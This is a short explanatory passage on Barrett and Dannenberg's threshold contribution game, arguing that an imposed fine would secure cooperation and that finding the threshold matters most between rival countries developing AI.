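The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could not force one another to contribute, as a government could. A fine of €0.85 for each expensive chip a player failed to buy would have made buying worthwhile even with the widest range of possible thresholds, without anyone having to find the threshold first. Finding it matters most where no authority can impose such a fine, as between rival countries developing AI.
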